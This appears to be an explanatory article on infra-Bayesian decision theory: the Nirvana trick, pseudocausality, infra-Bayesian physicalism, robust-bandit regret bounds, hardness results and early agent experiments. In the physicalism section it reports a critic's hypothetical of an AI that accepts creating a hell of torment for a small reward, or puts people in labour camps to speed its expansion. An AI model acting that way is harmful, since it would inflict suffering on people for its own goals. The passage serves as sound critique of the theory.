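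| Agent's policy | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | Nirvana (would have been 0) | 10 |
| Two-box | Nirvana (would have been 11) | 1 | 1 |

To avoid Nirvana, Murphy always picks the copy with the correct prediction. One-boxing then guarantees 10 and two-boxing guarantees 1, so the agent one-boxes. Without Nirvana, one-boxing would guarantee 0 and two-boxing 1, so the agent would two-box.

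The trick depends on the worst-case rule. An agent that averaged over the two copies would assign both policies infinite value, because each has some chance of contradicting Omega. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy gives another reason not to average over a set of possibilities, which is that it is unclear what the average would mean in an infinite-dimensional space.

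### Predictions that the agent cannot expose

Murphy avoids a false prediction only if the agent has some chance of proving it false. In one version of the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see into both boxes, and Omega puts 10 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone if it saw the box was full. A policy must therefore specify what the agent does whether the second box is empty or full.

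| If the box is empty | If the box is full | Earned with a perfect Omega | Guaranteed under the Nirvana trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-box | one-box | 10 | 0 |
| one-box | two-box | 0 | 0 |
| two-box | one-box | 10 | 1 |
| two-box | two-box | 1 | 1 |

The third policy should earn 10, but Murphy can choose the copy in which Omega predicted two-boxing in both cases. The box is then empty, and the agent takes both boxes as predicted and earns 1. The prediction about the full box was wrong, but the agent never sees a full box and so cannot contradict it. The third and fourth policies therefore have the same guarantee, and the agent has no reason to prefer the third.

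Kosoy and Appel distinguish three kinds of hypothesis according to how the world may respond to the policy:

- A causal hypothesis comes from a set of ordinary environments, and these may include Nirvana.
- A pseudocausal hypothesis has no Nirvana, but it must treat policies alike where they behave alike. If an a-measure belongs to $\Theta(\pi)$ and gives weight only to histories that another policy $\pi'$ could also produce, it must belong to $\Theta(\pi')$ too.
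- An acausal hypothesis also has no Nirvana and need not meet this condition.

They prove that adding Nirvana turns any pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one, and that removing it recovers the original. The transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor is acausal because it violates pseudocausality. If an agent always two-boxes, the only possible history is "the box is empty and the agent takes both". An agent that two-boxes only when the box is empty would act the same way in that history, so pseudocausality requires the history to be possible for both agents. But a perfect Omega always gives the second agent a full box, so the history is impossible for that agent.

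A little noise makes the problem pseudocausal. If Omega sometimes fills the box by mistake, an agent that one-boxes on a full box has some chance of exposing a false prediction. When Nirvana is infinite, any nonzero chance is enough to deter Murphy. Kosoy and Appel can also handle the perfect predictor by labelling the contradiction "possible" and giving it an infinitesimal probability. This restores the right answer for an agent that already has the hypothesis, but a learner could never observe such a contradiction, however many times the problem was repeated.

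The trick can work even when the predictor is perfect. In another version of the transparent problem, Omega leaves the box empty only if it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. The best policy is to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full, which earns 11. If Omega wrongly predicts two-boxing on an empty box, the agent finds the box empty, takes it alone and exposes the error. Here the agent accepts a worse result in a bad situation to prevent it from arising. The trick fails for perfect predictors when the agent must accept a worse result in a good situation to make it possible, because a false prediction then keeps the agent out of the situation in which it could expose the error.

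Counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal because the agent has a 50% chance of being asked to pay, which would let it prove Omega wrong. Paying is worth \$4,950 on average, and refusing is worth nothing. After heads, evidential decision theory refuses to pay because the \$10,000 is no longer available. The infra-Bayesian agent still pays, because its update also counts the tails branch.

In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost \$1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the owner's choice, sends a letter demanding \$1,000 only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. An owner who would pay gets the letter 99% of the time and loses \$10,990 on average, including the termite damage. An owner who would refuse gets it only when there are termites and loses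 \$10,000 on average. An agent following evidential decision theory pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites, while one following causal decision theory refuses. The infra-Bayesian agent also refuses. Murphy gains nothing by mispredicting it, because if the blackmailer expected it to pay, it would get the letter 99% of the time and could prove the prediction wrong by refusing.

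### How much should Nirvana be worth?

Infinite reward causes mathematical problems. For example, if a branch the agent did not observe contained Nirvana, the update rule would add infinite value to the offset. Kosoy and Appel prefer a version in which Nirvana gives the maximum ordinary reward of 1 at every later step, which also fits learning theory better. But a finite reward deters Murphy only if the agent has a substantial chance of exposing the error.

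Appel illustrates this with Parfit's Hitchhiker. A traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver will rescue the traveller only if the driver predicts payment on arrival. The driver's predictions are 99% accurate. Being alive and keeping the money is worth 0.5, being alive after paying is worth 0.4, and death is worth 0. If the belief depends directly on the policy, paying is worth $0.99\times0.4=0.396$ and not paying is worth $0.01\times0.5=0.005$. With the Nirvana trick, and with Nirvana worth $N$, the values are:

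| Traveller's policy | Driver predicted payment | Driver predicted no payment |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.396 | $0.01N$ |
| Do not pay | $0.99N$ | 0.005 |

If $N=100$, paying guarantees 0.396 and not paying guarantees 0.005, which are the correct values. If $N=1$, the guarantees are 0.01 and 0.005. The traveller still pays, but only because Murphy now does best against a payer by making a false prediction, which has a 1% chance of being exposed. Appel warns that small changes to such a problem can produce the wrong decision. For instance, if the policy of paying carried a further loss of 0.006 whatever happened, its guarantee would fall to 0.004 and the traveller would not pay, even though paying would really be worth 0.39.

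Repetition can make up for a small chance of exposure. Gelb's *formalizing newcombian problems with fuzzy infra bayesianism* studies agents that face the same problem in many episodes. Murphy picks Omega's prediction at the start of each episode. If the agent contradicts the prediction, the history stops and that history's probability vanishes. Missing probability incurs no loss, so a contradiction is as good for the agent as a perfect result.

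In a single episode of the noisy transparent problem, this agent still has no reason to one-box on a full box, because two-boxing there is a perfect result. Over many episodes, the more often Murphy repeats the same false prediction, the more likely the agent is to get a chance to contradict it. If Omega fills the box by mistake 1% of the time, the chance that the agent never gets to contradict the prediction is 37% after 100 episodes and about 0.7% after 500. Murphy therefore does better to predict correctly in most episodes, and the agent then learns that one-boxing on a full box is the better choice.

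Gelb calls a problem pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy $\pi^*$ such that any other policy whose possible histories are all compatible with $\pi^*$ is also optimal. Gelb states a general theorem about what happens in these problems as the agent gives more and more weight to the future. The best result the agent can guarantee in the model approaches the best result possible in the actual problem, and policies that are optimal for the model in this limit are also optimal for the problem. If Omega is perfect and the prize depends on what the agent would do on seeing a full box, the problem is not pseudocausal, and the agent learns to expect an empty box whatever its policy.

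### Does the trick only return what the modeller put in?

Some readers think the Nirvana trick contributes nothing. The modeller decides which combinations of prediction and action are impossible, gives them infinite reward by hand, and relies on Murphy to avoid them, when it would be simpler to cross them out. These readers consider the failure in the transparent problem significant because it shows that the agent never worked out what follows from being predictable. A related complaint is that the agent behaves like an evidential decision theorist who gives no credence to worlds where Omega errs. That is true in Newcomb's problem, but the two choose differently in counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail.

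Kosoy replies that the later mathematics has no Nirvana state, because the probability of a contradictory history vanishes, as in Gelb's model. This removes the odd-looking reward but does not answer most of the objection, since the modeller still specifies which histories are contradictory. Kosoy treats the point as a detail.

The more important reply is that these puzzles should test learning. Evidential and causal decision theory assume an agent that already knows how the world works, but the relevant comparison is between learners that face such games repeatedly. An ordinary reinforcement learner does not in general converge to the best reward, but an infra-Bayesian one provably does if the problem is pseudocausal and the right hypothesis is in its class. The modeller therefore need not tell the agent which game it is in, but must still supply a class of hypotheses that includes the game.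 *Belief functions and decision theory* calls its own verdicts on the puzzles "cheating, in a sense", because they assume that the agent starts with the right hypothesis.

Convergence alone is also not hard to achieve. Kosoy notes that an agent could use a standard bandit algorithm to try out whole policies and keep those that do well. But this is blind trial and error, and Kosoy wants a learner that exploits regularities in the world, including those in how others predict the learner's choices. Infra-Bayesian theory sets a standard for such a learner but doesn't supply an efficient algorithm.

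Kosoy has argued that agents should not be expected to succeed on transparent Newcomb. A learner has to discard a hypothesis when it observes something impossible under that hypothesis, but some problems reward an agent for sticking to the hypothesis's recommended policy even then. Kosoy calls this "too updateless" and suspects there is a theorem showing that no learner can do it. Some limit on which problems count as fair is necessary anyway, because anyone can invent a game that rewards agents for choosing the first option in alphabetical order. Kosoy proposes making pseudocausality part of that limit.

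One critic answered that a good learner should solve these problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy's argument is also not decisive for transparent Newcomb, where the hypothesis rules out a full box only if the agent would two-box on seeing one, and predicts a full box if the agent would one-box.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy later noted that infra-Bayesian physicalism, a successor theory developed by Kosoy and Appel, gives a different answer to this problem. It starts from the fact that an agent is part of the world it reasons about. On AXRP in 2021, Kosoy said that models which treat an AI as separate from its environment can leave out ways it could fail.

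AIXI, which favours short programs that produce its own observations, illustrates the problem. Even if the laws of physics are short, such a program must also specify on which planet, at what moment and in which agent those observations occur. This extra part, called the "bridge rule", makes the true hypothesis much longer, so AIXI needs more data to learn it. It also biases AIXI toward believing that it occupies an easily described place in the universe. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that this bias could lead AIXI to believe it was in a simulation that someone had set up at such a place.

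A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe from outside and needs no bridge rule. It combines beliefs about physics with beliefs about the results of computations, including the agent's own program, and about how the two are related. The theory defines which computations the universe is running, and the agent's values depend only on that. If the agent stops modelling the world as trees and people and starts modelling it as atoms, its values still apply, because they never referred to trees or people. Matolcsi, who is otherwise critical, considers this an advantage of the theory, but he says the hypotheses are still not short, since they must include guesses about computations that the agent has not carried out. Kosoy replies that any agent needs such guesses.

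Kosoy says that in a straightforward repeated version of transparent Newcomb, a physicalist agent one-boxes when it sees a full box, even if Omega is a perfect predictor. It still departs from updateless decision theory in stranger cases. In one, the agent presses button A or B and then plays Newcomb's problem, and Omega fills the box only if the agent would one-box whichever button it pressed. An updateless agent one-boxes, but a physicalist agent might two-box because it regards a version of itself that pressed the other button as "not really me" and therefore as unpredictable.

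The most serious objection is that such an agent cannot give any experience a value below zero, because the monotonicity principle implies that running an additional computation never makes the universe worse. Matolcsi gives the example of an agent that could create a hell, torment people for ages and get an ice cream in return. The agent accepts, because the ice cream has positive value and the torment cannot have negative value. Matolcsi concluded in 2023 that the principle was too deeply built into the theory to remove, and that he would rather face an AI that killed everyone than one unable to regard anything as worse than nonexistence. He also argued that ordinary infra-Bayesianism leads to the same principle under one fairly natural assumption.

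The best reply Matolcsi had heard from Kosoy was that the available universe is probably finite, so any region used for torment can't be used for something good. This gives the agent a reason to avoid hells that merely take up room, but doesn't prevent suffering that is useful. Matolcsi suggests that such an agent might put the Earth's population in labour camps to speed up its expansion into space. A designer could instead assign zero value to any whole process that includes torture, even if someone enjoys part of it, but Matolcsi doubts that anyone could anticipate every such case. Kosoy agreed that the problem was serious and that the replies might be wrong, and preferred to work out the mathematics before deciding.

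## What has been proved and tested about learning in this framework?

In 2023, David Matolcsi complained that infra-Bayesianism had many definitions and few results. He thought the general performance guarantees available then were weak, but found it plausible that the theory was a step toward better ones. The main quantitative results came later, beginning with robust bandits, a simple kind of repeated decision problem.

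### Robust bandits and their regret

In an ordinary bandit problem, each option, called an arm, pays out from a fixed but unknown distribution. In a robust bandit, each arm has a credal set instead. The learner knows how reward depends on the arm and the outcome, and it has a hypothesis class $H$, in which each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. In the version that Kosoy and Pathak use, Murphy first picks the true hypothesis $h^*$ from $H$ and keeps it hidden. Each of the $T$ rounds then has four steps:

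1. The learner picks an arm $x_t$.
2. Murphy picks any distribution in the credal set $h^*(x_t)$.
3. The learner sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from that distribution.
4. The learner receives the reward $r(x_t,y_t)$.

Murphy may pick a different distribution each time and may react to everything the learner has done so far. The learner's regret is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,y_t)\Big],\qquad V^*=\max_x\ \min_{P\in h^*(x)}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)].$$

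Here $V^*$ is the reward per round that a learner could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not Murphy's choices. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the learner's average reward eventually reaches at least $V^*$ or comes arbitrarily close to it.

This benchmark is easier to reach than the best reward actually available. Suppose the only hypothesis is that arm 1's average reward is between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2's is between 0.4 and 0.8. Then $V^*$ is 0.4, and a learner that always picks arm 2 has no regret, even if arm 1 gives 0.7 every time and arm 2 gives 0.4. The usual theory of adversarial bandits compares the learner with the best single arm in hindsight, so this learner's regret would be 0.3 a round. But that standard can be impossible to meet. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* cites a family of reinforcement learning problems in which regret against the best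 action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

As with the partly predictable bit stream, a richer hypothesis class strengthens the guarantee. If the class also contains the hypothesis that arm 1 averages 0.7, and this is true, a learner with low regret under every hypothesis must earn close to 0.7.

Matolcsi noticed that the benchmark even allows an agent to do things it knows are harmful. Suppose an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, and then something unexpectedly good happens elsewhere. The agent is now earning more reward than the true hypothesis guarantees, so it could lose the surplus by touching the stove and still satisfy its regret bound. Kosoy replied that natural algorithms would not do this, because they follow the best policy of some hypothesis that still looks plausible and would touch the stove only if that hypothesis made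 it worthwhile. But Kosoy conceded that a rich enough prior may always contain such a hypothesis.

### How quickly regret can grow

Kosoy (2024) gives the example, in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, of a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day to reduce waiting. The residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed but unknown average number of trips to the beach and the cinema combined. How they divide those trips depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. A hypothesis therefore specifies the average total and leaves the division to Murphy. Ordinary bandit theory does not apply because the drivers' behaviour is not stable. Standard results for adversarial bandits do not apply either, because there are infinitely many possible timings and a slight change in one might abruptly alter the traffic.

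In the general version, each hypothesis restricts the expected outcome through linear equations whose coefficients depend on the arm and on an unknown vector. The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the evidence. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed value and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome lets it narrow the set substantially. If the chosen hypothesis is wrong, either the outcomes eventually conflict with it or the learner still earns about the guaranteed value. The learner therefore doesn't need to identify the true hypothesis, and may never do so.

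Kosoy proves that the regret of this algorithm is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt{T}+D_Z^2\,C\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. With those factors ignored, regret of $\sqrt T$ means a loss of 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 a round. The other quantities describe the problem:

- $D_Z$ is the dimension of the space that contains the unknown vector.
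- $D_W$ is the number of independent equations.
- $C$ is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards.
- $S$ is the sine of an angle. It is small when the solutions of the equations only graze the edge of the set of possible outcomes, so that a slight error about the equations can greatly change what Murphy is able to do.
- $R$ acts like a condition number, which measures how much a calculation can magnify small errors.

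Kosoy also shows that regret must depend on $S$ and $R$. In one family of problems, the angle becomes shallower as the number of rounds $T$ grows, and regret grows at least as fast as $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe an arm. With 21 dimensions, this rate is $T^{0.9}$. In the limit, the hypotheses in this family become inequalities. So it can be much harder to learn that the expected outcome lies on one side of a boundary than that it lies exactly on the boundary, even though knowing only the side is a natural kind of partial knowledge.

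Regret grows more slowly, only with the logarithm of $T$, when the hypotheses are well separated. This means that whenever a wrong hypothesis would lead the learner to a bad arm, the expected outcomes it allows for that arm are at least some fixed distance from those that the true hypothesis allows.

Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, reduces the main bound's dependence on dimension from $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$ and extends the theory to reinforcement learning. An arm can now be a policy for a whole episode, and its outcome the full record of that episode. In the tabular case, with finitely many states and actions, Murphy picks each next state and reward from a credal set that depends on the current state and action. For $T$ episodes of $L$ steps, with $N$ states and $A$ actions, regret is at most $\tilde O(L\sqrt{N^3AT})$ if the total reward in an episode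 is bounded. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$.

The method separates prediction from choice. For prediction, Appel and Kosoy use an imaginary betting market with one bettor for each hypothesis. A bettor bets against the market when the market's prediction falls outside the credal set of the bettor's hypothesis. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. If its predictions kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, that hypothesis's bettor would eventually have more than the total wealth, which is impossible.

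A prediction can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, the hypothesis may be that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, while the true average is 0.8 and the market keeps predicting 0.9. Another bettor, a pessimist, profits from such overestimates and so limits them.

The learner chooses an action that limits how much it could lose under any hypothesis that its next observation would probably not distinguish from its current prediction. The "decision-estimation coefficient", which Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary learning problems, measures how small the learner can make this loss. In Appel and Kosoy's version, a hypothesis counts as hard to distinguish if its credal set nearly contains the prediction. If the learner can also predict well enough, the rate at which the coefficient shrinks determines whether any algorithm can achieve regret of order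 $T^p$ for some $p$ below 1. This is a general test of what robust learners can learn, though the upper and lower bounds on regret still differ.

### A learner that a computer could run

A low regret bound is of little practical use if the learner needs an astronomical amount of computation to pick each arm. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak published the first polynomial-time learner with regret of about $\sqrt T$ for a class they call linear robust bandits. Its running time grows only as a power of the problem's size and the number of rounds. The arms and outcomes are points in two balls, which may have any number of dimensions, and the reward is linear. Each hypothesis requires the expected outcome $y$ of arm $x$ to satisfy

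$$Cy+Bx+d=0,$$

where the learner does not know the matrices $B$ and $C$ or the vector $d$.

The learner combines each arm and outcome into one vector, $(1,x,y)$. The true equations confine the average of this vector to a subspace, and the learner has to discover enough of that subspace to choose well. Without noise, it could add a whole direction to its estimate of the subspace each time it saw something new. Because outcomes are noisy, it instead keeps an ellipsoid that starts small and grows in the directions it has observed.

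The ellipsoid contains the outcomes that the learner expects Murphy to be able to produce. Murphy may have other options the learner has not seen, so the worst case inside the ellipsoid tends to look better than the real one. The learner picks the arm whose worst case looks best. Hidden options that Murphy never uses do not reduce the learner's reward. If Murphy does use them, the average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid and the learner enlarges it.

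In the simpler of the paper's two algorithms, the learner plays one arm for a block of $n$ rounds, then enlarges the ellipsoid if the average falls outside it. Each enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so only about $\log n$ blocks can lead to one, and each of these adds at most about $n$ to the regret. The other $T/n$ blocks add about $\sqrt n$ each. The total regret is roughly $n\log n+T/\sqrt n$, which is about $T^{2/3}$ when $n$ is set to about $T^{2/3}$.

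The better algorithm does not always wait for a block of fixed length to end. It also considers every possible outcome, with a penalty for those far from what it has seen, and picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\min_y\big[r(x,y)+\lambda\,p(x,y)\big].$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the squared length of $(1,x,y)$, measured relative to the ellipsoid's width in that direction, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. After $n$ rounds with average outcome $\bar y$, the regret of the block is at most about $\lambda n\,p(x,\bar y)+n/\lambda$. The learner ends the block and enlarges the ellipsoid when $n\,p(x,\bar y)$ reaches 1, so a block may last only a few rounds if the arm's outcomes are surprising and much longer otherwise. There are about $\log T$ blocks, so total regret is about $\lambda\log T+T/\lambda$, or roughly $\sqrt T$ when $\lambda=\sqrt T$. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case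 and already require regret of this order, so no learner can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors.

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved the regret bound from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt T$, working from notes that Kosoy and Pathak had made over a few months of research. They had proved the $T^{2/3}$ bound and the hardness results mostly by themselves, with some help from GPT models in finding relevant literature. Over 10,000 rounds, the improvement lowers the regret bound from about 464 to 100 if constants and logarithms are ignored.

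The learner must still pick the arm whose minimum over all outcomes is largest. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to turn this minimum into a maximum, which leaves a single maximization problem. That problem has a fixed number of quadratic constraints, whatever the dimension, so an algorithm by Daniel Bienstock can solve it in polynomial time.

### Small changes that make learning intractable

Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several modest generalisations of their class are NP-hard to learn. An efficient learner for any of them would give an efficient, possibly randomised, algorithm for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

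- **Simplex outcomes.** The ball of outcomes becomes a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. An efficient learner could then find the division of a graph's points into two groups that puts the most connections between the groups.
- **Polytope arms.** The ball of arms becomes a flat-sided shape such as a cube. A cube in $n$ dimensions has only $2n$ faces but $2^n$ corners. A simplex of arms is still easy, because it has few corners and the learner needs to consider only those.
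- **Trilinear constraints.** The numbers that multiply the outcome in the equations may now depend on the arm. Kosoy's 2024 bound covers these problems, so a learner can achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$, but not with a practical amount of computation in every case.
- **Easy planning.** In the first three cases, it is already hard to find the best arm when the hypothesis is known. In the fourth, each arm and each hypothesis corresponds to a choice of $k$ points, and the best arm is simply the one with the same points as the true hypothesis. Murphy shows the learner the same graph in every round. This is consistent with every hypothesis whose points are all joined to one another, so a learner with low regret would have to find such a group in the graph, which is itself NP-hard.

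The simplex result is probably the most serious limit, because the probability distributions over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex. Linear constraints on the probabilities can make even a game with a few dozen possible results harder to learn than one whose outcomes fill a ball. But these results concern the hardest cases, and classes with more structure may still have efficient learners.

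### The first working agents

Aryal and colleagues tested infra-Bayesian agents in small simulations in May 2026. They first checked whether an agent with no Knightian uncertainty behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, and the two agents' results matched in four two-armed bandit problems.

The next test used the arms described earlier, with average rewards of 0.3–0.7 and 0.4–0.8. An unknown process picked new averages within these ranges at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guaranteed it an average of at least 0.4. Arm 2's average can be at most 0.3 below arm 1's, while arm 1's can be up to 0.5 below arm 2's. But the Bayesian agents used for comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of averages, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2. The test also involved no learning, since the infra-Bayesian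 agent would stay with arm 2 however often arm 1 did better.

In Newcomb's problem with the earlier payoffs, one-boxing is worth $10\alpha$ and two-boxing is worth $11-10\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the predictor's accuracy. One-boxing is therefore better above an accuracy of 55%, and the agent switched at that point. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy beforehand, so the experiment confirms that the program calculates correctly but does not test whether an agent could discover that it faces a predictor.

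The "trap bandit" did require learning, because the agent did not know which of two arms gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which did so with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better but had Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky. The "greedy" Bayesian always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

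| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's. Each pull of the weaker arm there adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. Since the worst case is always the risky world, the agent behaved much like a Bayesian that was nearly certain it was in the risky world.

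The Bayesian's failure also required a prior that gave risky worlds very little probability. The regret figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm lost an average of 9.6 relative to the other arm, which corresponds to a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. On those numbers, a Bayesian that knew which arm looked better would avoid that arm if it gave risky worlds a probability above 4%.

The experiments show an advantage for infra-Bayesian agents only over Bayesian agents with hand-picked priors, in problems where actions do not change the state of the world. This is narrower than the claim in the paper's title that infra-Bayesian agents "outperform classical RL for worst-case robustness". Aryal and colleagues also note that their agents' regret, which they measure against the best policy for the actual world, still grows linearly. That standard is harsher than $V^*$, so the linear growth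 does not conflict with the theorems, but the experiments do not demonstrate the $\sqrt T$ learning that the theorems guarantee.

### Traps, rich priors and computation

Disasters in the trap bandit cause large losses, but the game continues afterwards. In learning theory, "trap" usually means an irreversible mistake. Suppose that in one world, choosing $X$ first permanently leads to the best reward and choosing $Y$ first permanently leads to the worst, while in another world the effects are reversed. No learner can have low regret in both, because the first action is its only chance to find out which world it is in, and the effects of that action are permanent. Robust hypotheses do not remove this difficulty. The bandit theorems avoid it because the same arms are available in every round, and the reinforcement learning theorem avoids it because every episode starts afresh.

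The classes covered by the bounds are also much simpler than the real world. The bandit results apply only to hypotheses that a modest number of linear parameters can describe. In the tabular result, regret grows with the number of states to the power of 1.5, and any detailed description of a physical environment would have an astronomical number of states. The betting market can in principle handle a very large finite class, because its prediction error grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. But it needs a separate bettor for each hypothesis, so the computation it requires grows with the number of hypotheses. Nobody has yet combined a prior rich enough for the real world with a learner efficient enough to use it.

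*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* leaves open whether even tabular reinforcement learning has an efficient robust algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$ that depends only polynomially on the numbers of states, actions and steps. A polynomial-time algorithm exists for a closely related two-player game, but it requires the learner to see its opponent's moves. When the opponent is Murphy, the learner would have to see which distribution the world had picked, but it sees only the outcome.
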